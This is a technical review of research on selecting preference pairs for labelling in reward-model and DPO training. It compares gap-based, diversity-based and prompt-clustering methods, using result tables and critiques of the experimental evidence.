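DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest possible gap, which is one answer's upper bound minus the other's lower bound. Here it compares the correct, polite answer with the one that uses an unusual method, because the gap could be as large as 4.3. DRTS draws a random reward for each answer from between its bounds and picks the answer with the highest reward, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. It usually compares the correct, polite answer with the wrong one, but in about one case in eight the answer with the unusual method gets the lowest reward.

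Older rules choose different pairs. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) picks the highest-scoring answer in each of the two draws, so it tends to compare the two correct answers. InfoMax chooses the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain, which here is the answer with the unusual method and the wrong answer.

None of these rules compares a pair with the pairs chosen for other prompts. DRTS and DeltaUCB could select thousands of pairs that all contrast a correct answer with a wrong one, and the repetition would not affect the scores they assign.

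### Results for reward models and for DPO

The researchers used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, in batches of 64, and labelled one pair of responses per prompt. The labels came from Qwen3-235B, a large language model that scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers then trained a new reward model and a new DPO policy on each finished dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

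The table shows the improvement over that starting model, in points. The reward model results are on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements. The DPO results are averages over benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and treats the larger model's response as better.

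| Rule | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| DTS | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| DRTS | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| MaxMin | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| DeltaQwen | 10.0 | 13.7 |

For reward models, the advantage over random selection is small and may not be reliable. When the researchers repeated their two rules with five seeds, DRTS averaged 27.7 and DeltaUCB 28.2, which only match random selection. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect tuning. For each active rule, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best RewardBench 2 score, while random selection had no settings to tune. If all 12 were equally good and their scores varied as much as the repeated DRTS runs did, the best would be about 4 points above average by chance. That could account for all of the increase in DRTS's figure, but only part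 of the increase in DeltaUCB's.

Results on three other sets of prompts were somewhat more favourable. DeltaUCB beat random selection on all three, and DRTS did so on two. The reduction in labels was modest. The researchers report that a reward model needed 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the complete dataset, or about a third fewer labels.

The DPO results are stronger. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Averaged over five seeds, the gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points, still more than twice the gain from random selection. Much of the lead came from the chat benchmark, where a language model judges the answers. On instruction following, which a program checks against rules, the five-seed gains were 2.5 and 1.7 points, less than the 2.8 from random selection.

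The lead over random selection also depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length and needs no reference policy, random selection gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised random selection's gain by 12 points, more than the 8 points that DRTS added under DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best scores with fewer labels.

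MaxMin and DeltaQwen also make it doubtful that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates caused the DPO gains. MaxMin uses no such estimates and did nearly as well as DRTS, although it needs scores for all 30 responses. DeltaQwen needs no labels and did slightly better. InfoMax, which selects only for uncertainty, did worse than random selection. A large difference in quality between the two responses seems to be enough for DPO on these benchmarks.

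A large quality difference between responses isn't enough for training reward models. Most DeltaQwen pairs have one, but they always compare the same two models, and the reward model trained on them was by far the worst. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity. A reward model could do well on such data by learning to recognize the larger Qwen model's writing, which wouldn't help it compare responses from other models. Some of the assumed labels must also be wrong, since the larger model doesn't always give the better answer.

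### Large gaps, small gaps and label noise

Selection by reward gap is thus another possible explanation for gains that might seem to come from uncertainty or diversity. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of selection on datasets that already had labels. Its method, BeeS, is meant to find a small subset that trains a better policy, so it saves computation but not annotation.

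They argue that label noise pulls the learned weights towards zero. Suppose annotators who paid full attention would prefer the better of two responses 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If mistakes reverse one label in five, the better response is preferred in only 74% of the labels, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.05. Pairs with large gaps are less likely to have reversed labels, so choosing them counteracts this shrinkage.

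BeeS combines two estimates of the gap because a single reward model can be wrong. One estimate comes from a separate reward model, and the other from the implicit rewards of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. BeeS converts each gap into a probability that the label is right, then combines the two probabilities. Two values of 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair ranks near the top only if both estimates support its label.

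Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on different subsets of 2,000 pairs and used GPT-4 to calculate win rates:

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
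| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

A negative gap means that the implicit reward contradicts the label. Training on the most negative pairs was very harmful on all three datasets. This matters for the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which uses the absolute size of the gap because it selects pairs before they are labeled. If the judge then disagrees with the policy, the label may correct a confident mistake or may itself be wrong. Deng and colleagues point out that the most positive and most negative pairs have opposite effects on the trained policy, although the training loss falls quickly for both.

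BeeS beat random selection on every dataset here, and again with 6,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model. Its advantage over the full dataset is harder to interpret, because 2,000 random pairs also beat the full dataset on summaries and slightly on UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues also tested BeeS on newly generated responses, where training on 5,000 selected pairs per round produced better policies than training on all 20,000. They didn't test 5,000 random pairs, so part of the gain could have come from training on less data.

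A developer can also look for large gaps before collecting any labels. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to each prompt and use a reward model to predict the preference for every pair. They then score the prompt by the variance of these predictions around 50%. A pair with no gap adds nothing to the variance, while a pair with a 95% preference adds about 0.2 before averaging. "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the responses are nearly interchangeable, while "How to hack a computer?" scores high because some responses comply and others refuse.

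Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. Prompts with very low variance therefore can't change the policy much, but the theorem doesn't imply that training on high-variance prompts improves it. On UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better policies than training on all of them. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that experiment as human, although other researchers class the dataset as synthetic.

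Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They keep the 10% of labelled pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps because, they argue, these are the hardest for the model and produce larger gradients than pairs it already ranks correctly. This rule beat random selection on all four of their datasets, for both reward models and DPO. On UltraFeedback, reward-model accuracy was 73.3% with the selected pairs, 70.2% with random pairs and 73.9% with the full dataset.

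This conflicts with the table above, especially because Qi and colleagues rank by the signed gap and so take the most negative pairs first, even though their theory excludes those pairs as undesirable. The disagreement may come from the models used to calculate the gaps. Qi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter policy that had already been through several rounds of DPO, while the small model in BeeS was trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset itself. Neither explanation of difficulty is safe to rely on until someone tests both sets of gaps on the same data.

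### Whether gap-based selection also adds variety

Selecting pairs with large reward gaps tends to concentrate on one direction, so the chosen pairs can be similar to each other. For a linear reward, the gap is $w^\top z$. Among difference vectors $z$ of equal length, it is largest when $z$ points along the current weights $w$. If the reward already gives most weight to politeness, for example, large-gap selection tends to choose pairs whose responses differ mainly in politeness.

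A small-gap rule would pick the facts pairs, and it could pick pairs that differ in any direction to which the current reward gives little weight. It may therefore add variety by accident. But like other rules that favour near-ties, it would also pick pairs of nearly identical answers.

The available measurements fit this account only loosely, because they cover which models wrote the responses, not the responses' difference vectors. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, random selection used the 30 models almost equally, while DRTS and DeltaUCB concentrated on the strongest and weakest. Their datasets were therefore less diverse in source models than random ones, but produced better DPO policies.

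One of Qi and colleagues' baselines was DiverseEvol, which selects examples that are as dissimilar as possible. They adapted it from instruction tuning, where examples don't come in pairs. For reward models, it was more accurate than random selection on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. For DPO, it had a lower length-controlled win rate than random selection on three of the four. Their tables give no error bars, so the reward-model gains could be partly chance. Still, as in the DeltaQwen result, variety seems to help reward models more than it helps DPO. Small-gap selection beat DiverseEvol in both tasks on every dataset, so the kind of variety DiverseEvol measures can't account for small-gap selection's gains.

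### When random selection is enough

Random selection covers a contrast well when the contrast is common or many pairs are labeled. Suppose only 1% of pairs differ in correctness. A random sample of 200 labeled pairs then contains about two that do, and with predictions near 50%, the standard error of the correctness weight is about 1.4, which is probably larger than the weight itself. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100, and the standard error falls to 0.2. A diversity method can still improve the estimate at that point, but the reward model has already learned to reward correctness. A test that compares selection methods only after 10,000 labels could easily miss an advantage that was large after 200.

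A gap-based rule needs a pool whose responses differ in quality. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* restricted DRTS to responses from the 15 largest models, the DPO gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7, below what random selection achieved with all 30 models. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one policy wrote all the candidates, so large differences in quality were probably rare. A pool without bad answers can still contain many contrasts for a diversity method to measure, because equally good answers can differ in tone, length or approach.

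The policy in *ActiveUltraFeedback* was larger than any in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and gained more, so a strong base model doesn't by itself rule out gains. But there are signs that the gains shrink as models get stronger. On a chat benchmark, BeeS beat full-dataset training in length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The larger model's uncontrolled win rate was still 3 points higher than with full-dataset training.

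Small batches also help random selection compete with diversity methods in particular. These methods have much less repetition to remove when the pool offers one pair per prompt and the model updates often. *ActiveUltraFeedback* runs about 950 rounds of 64 prompts and selects one pair from each, so a batch can't repeat a prompt, and the ensemble learns from each batch before the next. BAL-PM's advantage over plain BALD, by contrast, came in batches of 320 from a pool where each post appeared six or seven times.

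BeeS can filter out some label noise because the labels already exist and some contradict both reward estimates. A rule that chooses pairs before labelling can only avoid pairs on which annotators are likely to split, and there is less random disagreement to avoid when a model supplies the labels. The model's systematic errors remain, and they may not show up in its benchmark scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that a Skywork reward model scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, against 74.4% for the judge eventually used, but that policies trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse.

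## Varied prompts or varied pairs

A developer with a budget for 2,000 labels could collect one on each of 2,000 prompts, or several on each of a few hundred. For a reward model with a linear head, this choice matters only if it changes how many independent contrasts the labelled pairs contain. New prompts therefore help only when they add contrasts that the earlier ones lacked. This follows from algebra, but experiments have only partly established how often new prompts add such contrasts.

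### What cancels

Write the features of a response as a sum of three parts:

$$h(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y).$$

The prompt part $a(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, like the topic in the toy model. The response part $b(y)$ records traits such as politeness or length in the same way under every prompt. The interaction $c(x,y)$ holds whatever depends on both. For two responses to one prompt, the difference vector is

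$$z = b(y_1) - b(y_2) + c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2).$$

The prompt part cancels when one response's vector is subtracted from the other's. If the interaction between prompt and response is also zero, the difference doesn't depend on the prompt at all, and the same polite-rude contrast under a thousand prompts gives a thousand copies of one vector. DPO has a similar property. As Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, raising a policy's scores for all responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the shift can't be detected by comparing responses to that prompt.

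In a cross-prompt comparison, $a(x_1) - a(x_2)$ stays in the difference vector. Comparing the polite router answer (5, 1, 1) with the rude cake answer (−5, 0, 1) gives (10, 1, 0). A label on this pair mostly gives information about the weight on topic, which never affects the choice between two answers to the same question. To separate topic from politeness, the developer also needs a comparison such as the rude router answer with the polite cake answer, which gives (10, −1, 0).

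Cross-prompt labels still helped most rules in Shen and colleagues' experiments, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggests when to expect this. The paper compares ordinary pairs with pairs drawn at random across prompts, using a golden reward model for the labels. In one test, each ordinary pair was the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, chosen to be similar, and cross-prompt comparisons improved the reward model significantly. The benefit shrank when the responses to each prompt were more diverse. This fits the algebra, because $b(y_1) - b(y_2)$ is close to zero for similar responses. But middle-ranked responses also have nearly equal rewards, so the test reduced both the variety and the reward gaps.

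### Ten labels spent two ways

Suppose ten traits of a response matter, each with its own feature, and there are no interactions. Every labelled pair contrasts one trait, with a difference vector of length 1. One developer labels one pair for each of ten prompts, and every pair contrasts a long answer with a short one. Another developer labels five pairs for each of two prompts, and each of the ten pairs contrasts a different trait. In the table, $V$ starts as the identity matrix and the $p(1-p)$ weights are left out.

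| | Ten prompts, length only | Two prompts, ten contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the labels' information | 1 | 10 |
| Determinant of $V$ | 11 | 1,024 |
| Summed variance | 9.09 | 5.00 |
| Variance of the length weight | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The developer with ten prompts has learned about only one weight, and the other nine are as uncertain as before. The estimate of that weight is more than five times as precise as under the other plan, which would be useful if only length were in doubt.

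More prompts did no harm here. Ten prompts with a different contrast under each would give the same matrix as two prompts with five each. The ten prompts would also be easier to arrange in one respect, because $k$ responses to a prompt give at most $k-1$ independent difference vectors. Five independent contrasts under one prompt therefore require at least six responses. In a dataset with two responses per prompt, measuring ten contrasts requires ten prompts.

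### When new prompts bring new contrasts

If the effect of length depends on the kind of prompt, two features can represent it, one for length in general and another that changes sign between technical questions and casual conversation. A long-short pair then has the difference vector (1, 1) under a technical prompt and (1, −1) under a casual one. These vectors are perpendicular, so labels on technical pairs give no information about casual pairs.

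Suppose the two prompts with five contrasts each are both technical, and all ten traits behave like length. Every casual pair is then perpendicular to every pair the developer has labelled. With the usual penalty on large weights, the reward model predicts 50% for each casual pair, and the novelty score of the casual length pair stays at its starting value of 2. If the developer instead splits the ten length labels evenly between technical and casual prompts, that score falls to 0.18. The length-only plan is then better for casual conversation, though it still covers just one trait.

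Han and colleagues' framework includes both extremes of generalization across prompts. In a linear policy with shared features, a label under one prompt can improve predictions under all the others. In a tabular policy, each combination of prompt and response has its own parameter, so the policy learns nothing about unlabeled prompts.

A large interaction doesn't always make new prompts necessary. Correctness has to be part of $c(x,y)$ because it depends on the prompt. "Cyril Ramaphosa" is right for one question and wrong for most others. But if the model encodes "correct for this prompt" along the same direction for every prompt, a correct-wrong pair under a new prompt repeats the old vector. New prompts add information when they change the direction that separates the two responses. Movva and colleagues found that the prompt didn't help predict labels, which suggests that such changes are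 modest for text embeddings, at least in data without objectively correct answers.

If the pool contains casual prompts and the features record the interaction, a method based on difference vectors will select the casual pairs on its own because they score high for novelty. If the features lack the interaction, technical and casual pairs look identical, so the method skips one kind. The reward model must then make the same prediction for both, and the choice of prompts determines that prediction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training finds the closest available fit to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

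Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the long answer to technical questions and 30% prefer it in casual conversation. A model without an interaction between length and prompt type predicts 80% for both if it is trained only on technical pairs. Its average loss on an even mixture is then 0.85, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% for everything. If it is trained on both kinds equally, it predicts 55% and does slightly better than 50% would. Varied prompts therefore give some protection against features that miss an interaction, and no calculation with those features could provide that protection.

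### Connectivity between training and test pairs

Whether a set of labels is good enough depends on the comparisons the reward model will face later. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity. Let $P$ be the distribution of training pairs, $Q$ the distribution of test pairs, and $\Delta f$ the reward gap that a reward function $f$ assigns to a pair. Connectivity is

$$\lambda(P,Q) = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]},$$

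where $f$ and $g$ range over all the reward functions the model can represent. The formula looks for two reward functions that nearly agree on the training pairs and disagree as much as possible on the test pairs. A connectivity of zero means that some error on the test pairs would leave no trace in training. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the ratio is always 1.

For a linear head, connectivity can be calculated from the difference vectors $z$. It is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_P\,\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the averages of $zz^\top$ over training and test pairs. If there are no interactions and the test uses the ten traits equally, connectivity is 0 for the length-only labels and 1 for the ten-contrast labels. It is also 0 if the test includes casual prompts but all the labels come from technical prompts.

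Pukdee and colleagues bound the squared error of the reward gaps by a quantity proportional to $1/\lambda$. A small error changes the predicted winner only if the true gap is small too, so accuracy also depends on the size of the true gaps, which they call margins. Unlike the Fisher information, connectivity doesn't depend on the current reward estimate, because it leaves out the $p(1-p)$ weights.

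The measure was tested on real data by training linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback and were relabeled by a Skywork reward model. The results are averages over five seeds.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
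| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both large margins and good connectivity. SHP did better than the two datasets that emphasize safety despite its smaller margins, and UltraFeedback did best with large margins and the second-highest connectivity. But four datasets are limited evidence for judging two explanations. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of Helpful and Harmless, yet the reward model trained on it was no less accurate. The datasets also differ in who labelled them and by what standard, which can change accuracy on the Skywork labels even if coverage stays the same.

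The connectivity values are hard to trust. UltraFeedback should score close to 1 on its own test set, but it scores 0.0009, less than SHP. Sampling error explains some of this. If the features were Gaussian, estimating $\Sigma_P$ for 4,096 features from 10,000 pairs would lower the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to about 0.13, and error in $\Sigma_Q$ could lower it further. The measure also quadruples when every difference vector doubles in length, so SHP might score highest because its responses differ strongly, not because they differ in more ways.

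Pukdee and colleagues ran simulations in which the true reward was known and varied how they drew the losing responses. Connectivity was highest, at about 4, when the losing responses were close to a uniform sample, and fell below 0.04 when they were almost always the worst or almost always the best available. Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Changing the losing responses to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true margins were large.

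These results support the idea that labels should cover the contrasts in the test. They don't separate the effect of varying prompts from the effect of varying pairs, because the four real datasets differ in both and the simulations varied only the responses.

### More prompts or more responses for the same budget

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) varied both prompts and responses in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They took prompts from the Helpful and Harmless data, each with two responses, and added two more responses per prompt from other models. A reward model ranked the responses. They built training sets with the same total number of responses and used them to fine-tune OPT-1.3B (2022) and LLaMA-7B (2023). They trained on either the whole ranking or only its top response. The table gives the average score from a second reward model.

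| Prompts × responses | Pairs | OPT, ranking | OPT, top response | LLaMA, ranking | LLaMA, top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 24,000 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 48,000 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 72,000 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 56.1 |

Fewer prompts with more responses did better in every column. The same was true with an eighth of the budget, with small exceptions for three responses. Song and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-4 as the judge. They suggest that a modest number of prompts is enough to draw out the model's existing knowledge, while more responses give a clearer signal of what people prefer.

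However, the budget fixes the number of responses, not the number of comparisons. Four responses make six pairs, so the set with the fewest prompts has three times as many pairs as the set with the most. By the $k-1$ rule, it has up to 36,000 independent contrasts instead of 24,000. Ranking four responses by pairwise comparison takes up to five judgements, so the last row could need up to 60,000 judgements from an annotator, compared with 24,000 for the first.

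Better top responses alone could produce much of the improvement, since the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two. Training on only the top response uses no comparisons, yet it gained 2.4 points for OPT and 1.5 for LLaMA, close to the gains from training on rankings. Song and colleagues didn't train reward models on these sets, so the experiment provides little evidence about the sets' coverage.

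They don't dismiss prompt variety. In a later test, adding examples that shared few word sequences with the existing ones improved the trained models more than adding random examples did.

Other experiments vary the pairs but keep the same pool of prompts. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) choose a subset of the available responses for both quality and diversity, then collect preferences only within that subset. DPO on these preferences outperforms standard DPO at the same annotation budget, though selecting for quality may account for part of the gain.

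Han and colleagues generate a larger pool of responses to each prompt and optimize how often to label each pair. They derive their criterion from matching upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on the chosen pairs through a single information matrix, and the criterion is a trace, as in A-optimality, but focused on the directions that matter for the final policy. They optimize over all prompts together, so one prompt can receive many labels and another none. They report that their designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules on movie reviews and on the Helpful and Harmless data. Because the designs can shift labels between prompts as well as between pairs, we can't tell from the overall gain which of the two helped.

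*ActiveUltraFeedback* does hold the prompts fixed, but none of its rules selected for variety.

### Clustering the prompts

The usual way to spread labels over varied prompts is to embed the prompts, group them into clusters and sample from every cluster. *ALMA* (2024), a method for training chat models with few human labels, chose 50,000 synthetic prompts this way. Policies trained on them did better on every alignment benchmark than policies trained on 50,000 random prompts, particularly on benchmarks with long or difficult questions. The researchers suggest that random sampling takes too many common prompts and too few rare ones. Including more rare prompts would help a policy even if the pairs tested the same contrasts, because the policy also has to learn to answer those prompts.

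Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, tested several forms of clustering for online DPO. Their method, DOTA, chooses prompts before the policy has written any responses to them:

1. Generate pairs for a random 3% of the prompts. Use them to fine-tune a text encoder so that each prompt's embedding lies near the embedding of its complete pair.
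2. Embed all the prompts and cluster them (125 clusters for the Helpful and Harmless data).
3. Sample prompts from one cluster, generate two responses to each, and have a reward model choose the winners.
4. Score the cluster by the average of $\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, which is high when the policy favours the losing responses.
5. Return to clusters with high scores or few visits until the batch contains 30% of the prompts, then train the policy.

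The encoder in step 1 is meant to group prompts by the pairs they will produce, which puts DOTA between prompt-level and pair-level selection. But it embeds the pair as a whole instead of taking a difference, so the topic probably still has a large influence on the grouping.

The table gives average scores on open-ended questions after training on 30% of the prompts. "Prompt-only clusters" skips step 1 and uses the unmodified encoder.

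| Selection | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 57.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| DOTA, prompt-only clusters | 60.4 | 71.8 | 70.2 |
| DOTA, response-aware clusters | 61.9 | 73.0 | 72.9 |

Using information about the responses added 1.2 to 2.7 points. The evidence on prompt-only clusters is less consistent than the table suggests. In a separate comparison on tasks with objective answers, Zhang and colleagues list the same accuracy, to two decimal places, for prompt-only clusters and random prompts on all three models. Two different selections would hardly ever agree so closely, so the prompt-only figures may repeat the random baseline by mistake.

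Most of DOTA's gain doesn't come from spreading prompts evenly. On the objective tasks, taking the same number of prompts from every cluster beat random selection by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, while the full method beat it by 2.7 to 3.5. Always returning to the cluster with the highest score did about 2 points worse than the full method. As in BAL-PM's ablations, variety helped most in combination with a measure of what the model still gets wrong. (DOTA's measure also favours clusters where the winning responses are long, because it adds up log-probabilities over all tokens.)

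Zhang and colleagues also ranked individual pairs by the same score, after generating and labelling pairs for every prompt. The results were within 0.3 points of DOTA's on the objective tasks, so choosing whole clusters lost almost no performance. That test doesn't compare prompt variety with pair variety, because ranking pairs by one score doesn't select for variety.

No published study appears to directly compare clustering prompts with choosing pairs that have varied difference vectors or gradients, using the same number of labels. BAL-PM's entropy-only version and Shen and colleagues' D-optimal rules come closest, but they were tested on different data with different reward models.

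### What else could explain a difference

Even a direct comparison could mislead, because the result depends on the pool. BAL-PM's Reddit pool contained each post several times, which favoured a rule that avoids repeated prompts. In DOTA's experiments each prompt gives one pair per round, so choosing a pair and choosing a prompt are the same decision. A fair test needs many prompts with many responses each. For example, a developer could compare these four ways of using 1,000 labels:

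- one random pair under each of 1,000 prompts;
- one pair under each of the same 1,000 prompts, chosen for varied difference vectors;
- five random pairs under each of 200 prompts;
- five pairs under each of the same 200 prompts, chosen for varied difference vectors.

Running each version with both random and clustered prompts would then show what clustering adds.

Reward gaps are harder to hold constant because methods based on the information matrix favour long difference vectors, which often come with large gaps. Pukdee and colleagues show in simulation that gaps affect accuracy on their own. When they spaced the rewards evenly without changing the true ranking of the responses, the smallest gaps widened and the trained models became more accurate, especially with few labels.

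It isn't even clear which way the gaps should bias a comparison, because Deng and colleagues got their best results with large gaps and Qi and colleagues with small ones. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) also favours small predicted gaps, and recommends using more of the budget in early rounds, but its labels came from a simulated annotator. People may take longer to judge such close pairs, and a budget counted in pairs doesn't include that extra time.

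A rule that selects prompts can also change the reward gaps in the selected pairs. Guo and colleagues' rule keeps prompts whose responses contrast strongly, regardless of how similar the prompts are to one another. It beat ranking by reward gap with all three reward models they tried, and its advantage was largest with the smallest and least reliable model. A comparison of selection methods should therefore include a control set of random pairs with the same distribution of predicted reward gaps and vector lengths.

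Differences in label quality also confound comparisons between whole datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the pairs in five public DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model's rankings matched only 70% to 80% of the labels, and the distribution of reward gaps varied between datasets. A model trained on a dataset with more varied pairs might therefore perform worse because more of the labels are wrong.

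The choice of measure can also decide the result in advance. D-optimal selection will tend to score best if coverage is measured by the determinant in the same features, and BAL-PM does well on a count of distinct prompts. Connectivity has the same weakness when the features that define it also guide the selection. If the encoder can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, measured coverage can be full even when no label concerns correctness.

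Testing on new responses with outside judges avoids this. Zhao and Jun did so in their best-of-eight test, using responses from a Qwen2.5 model. An average over ordinary prompts can still hide a gain on rare contrasts, so a test of coverage should also report accuracy separately for contrasts such as correctness, tone and length.

Building a test set also involves choosing between more prompts and more responses per prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined this choice with a fixed number of pairwise comparisons and a simulated annotator. When the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, including more responses per prompt in the test set made accuracy a better predictor of how well the chosen responses would score. This benefit faded quickly when the budget of comparisons was small, and it was not significant for policies trained by reinforcement learning.
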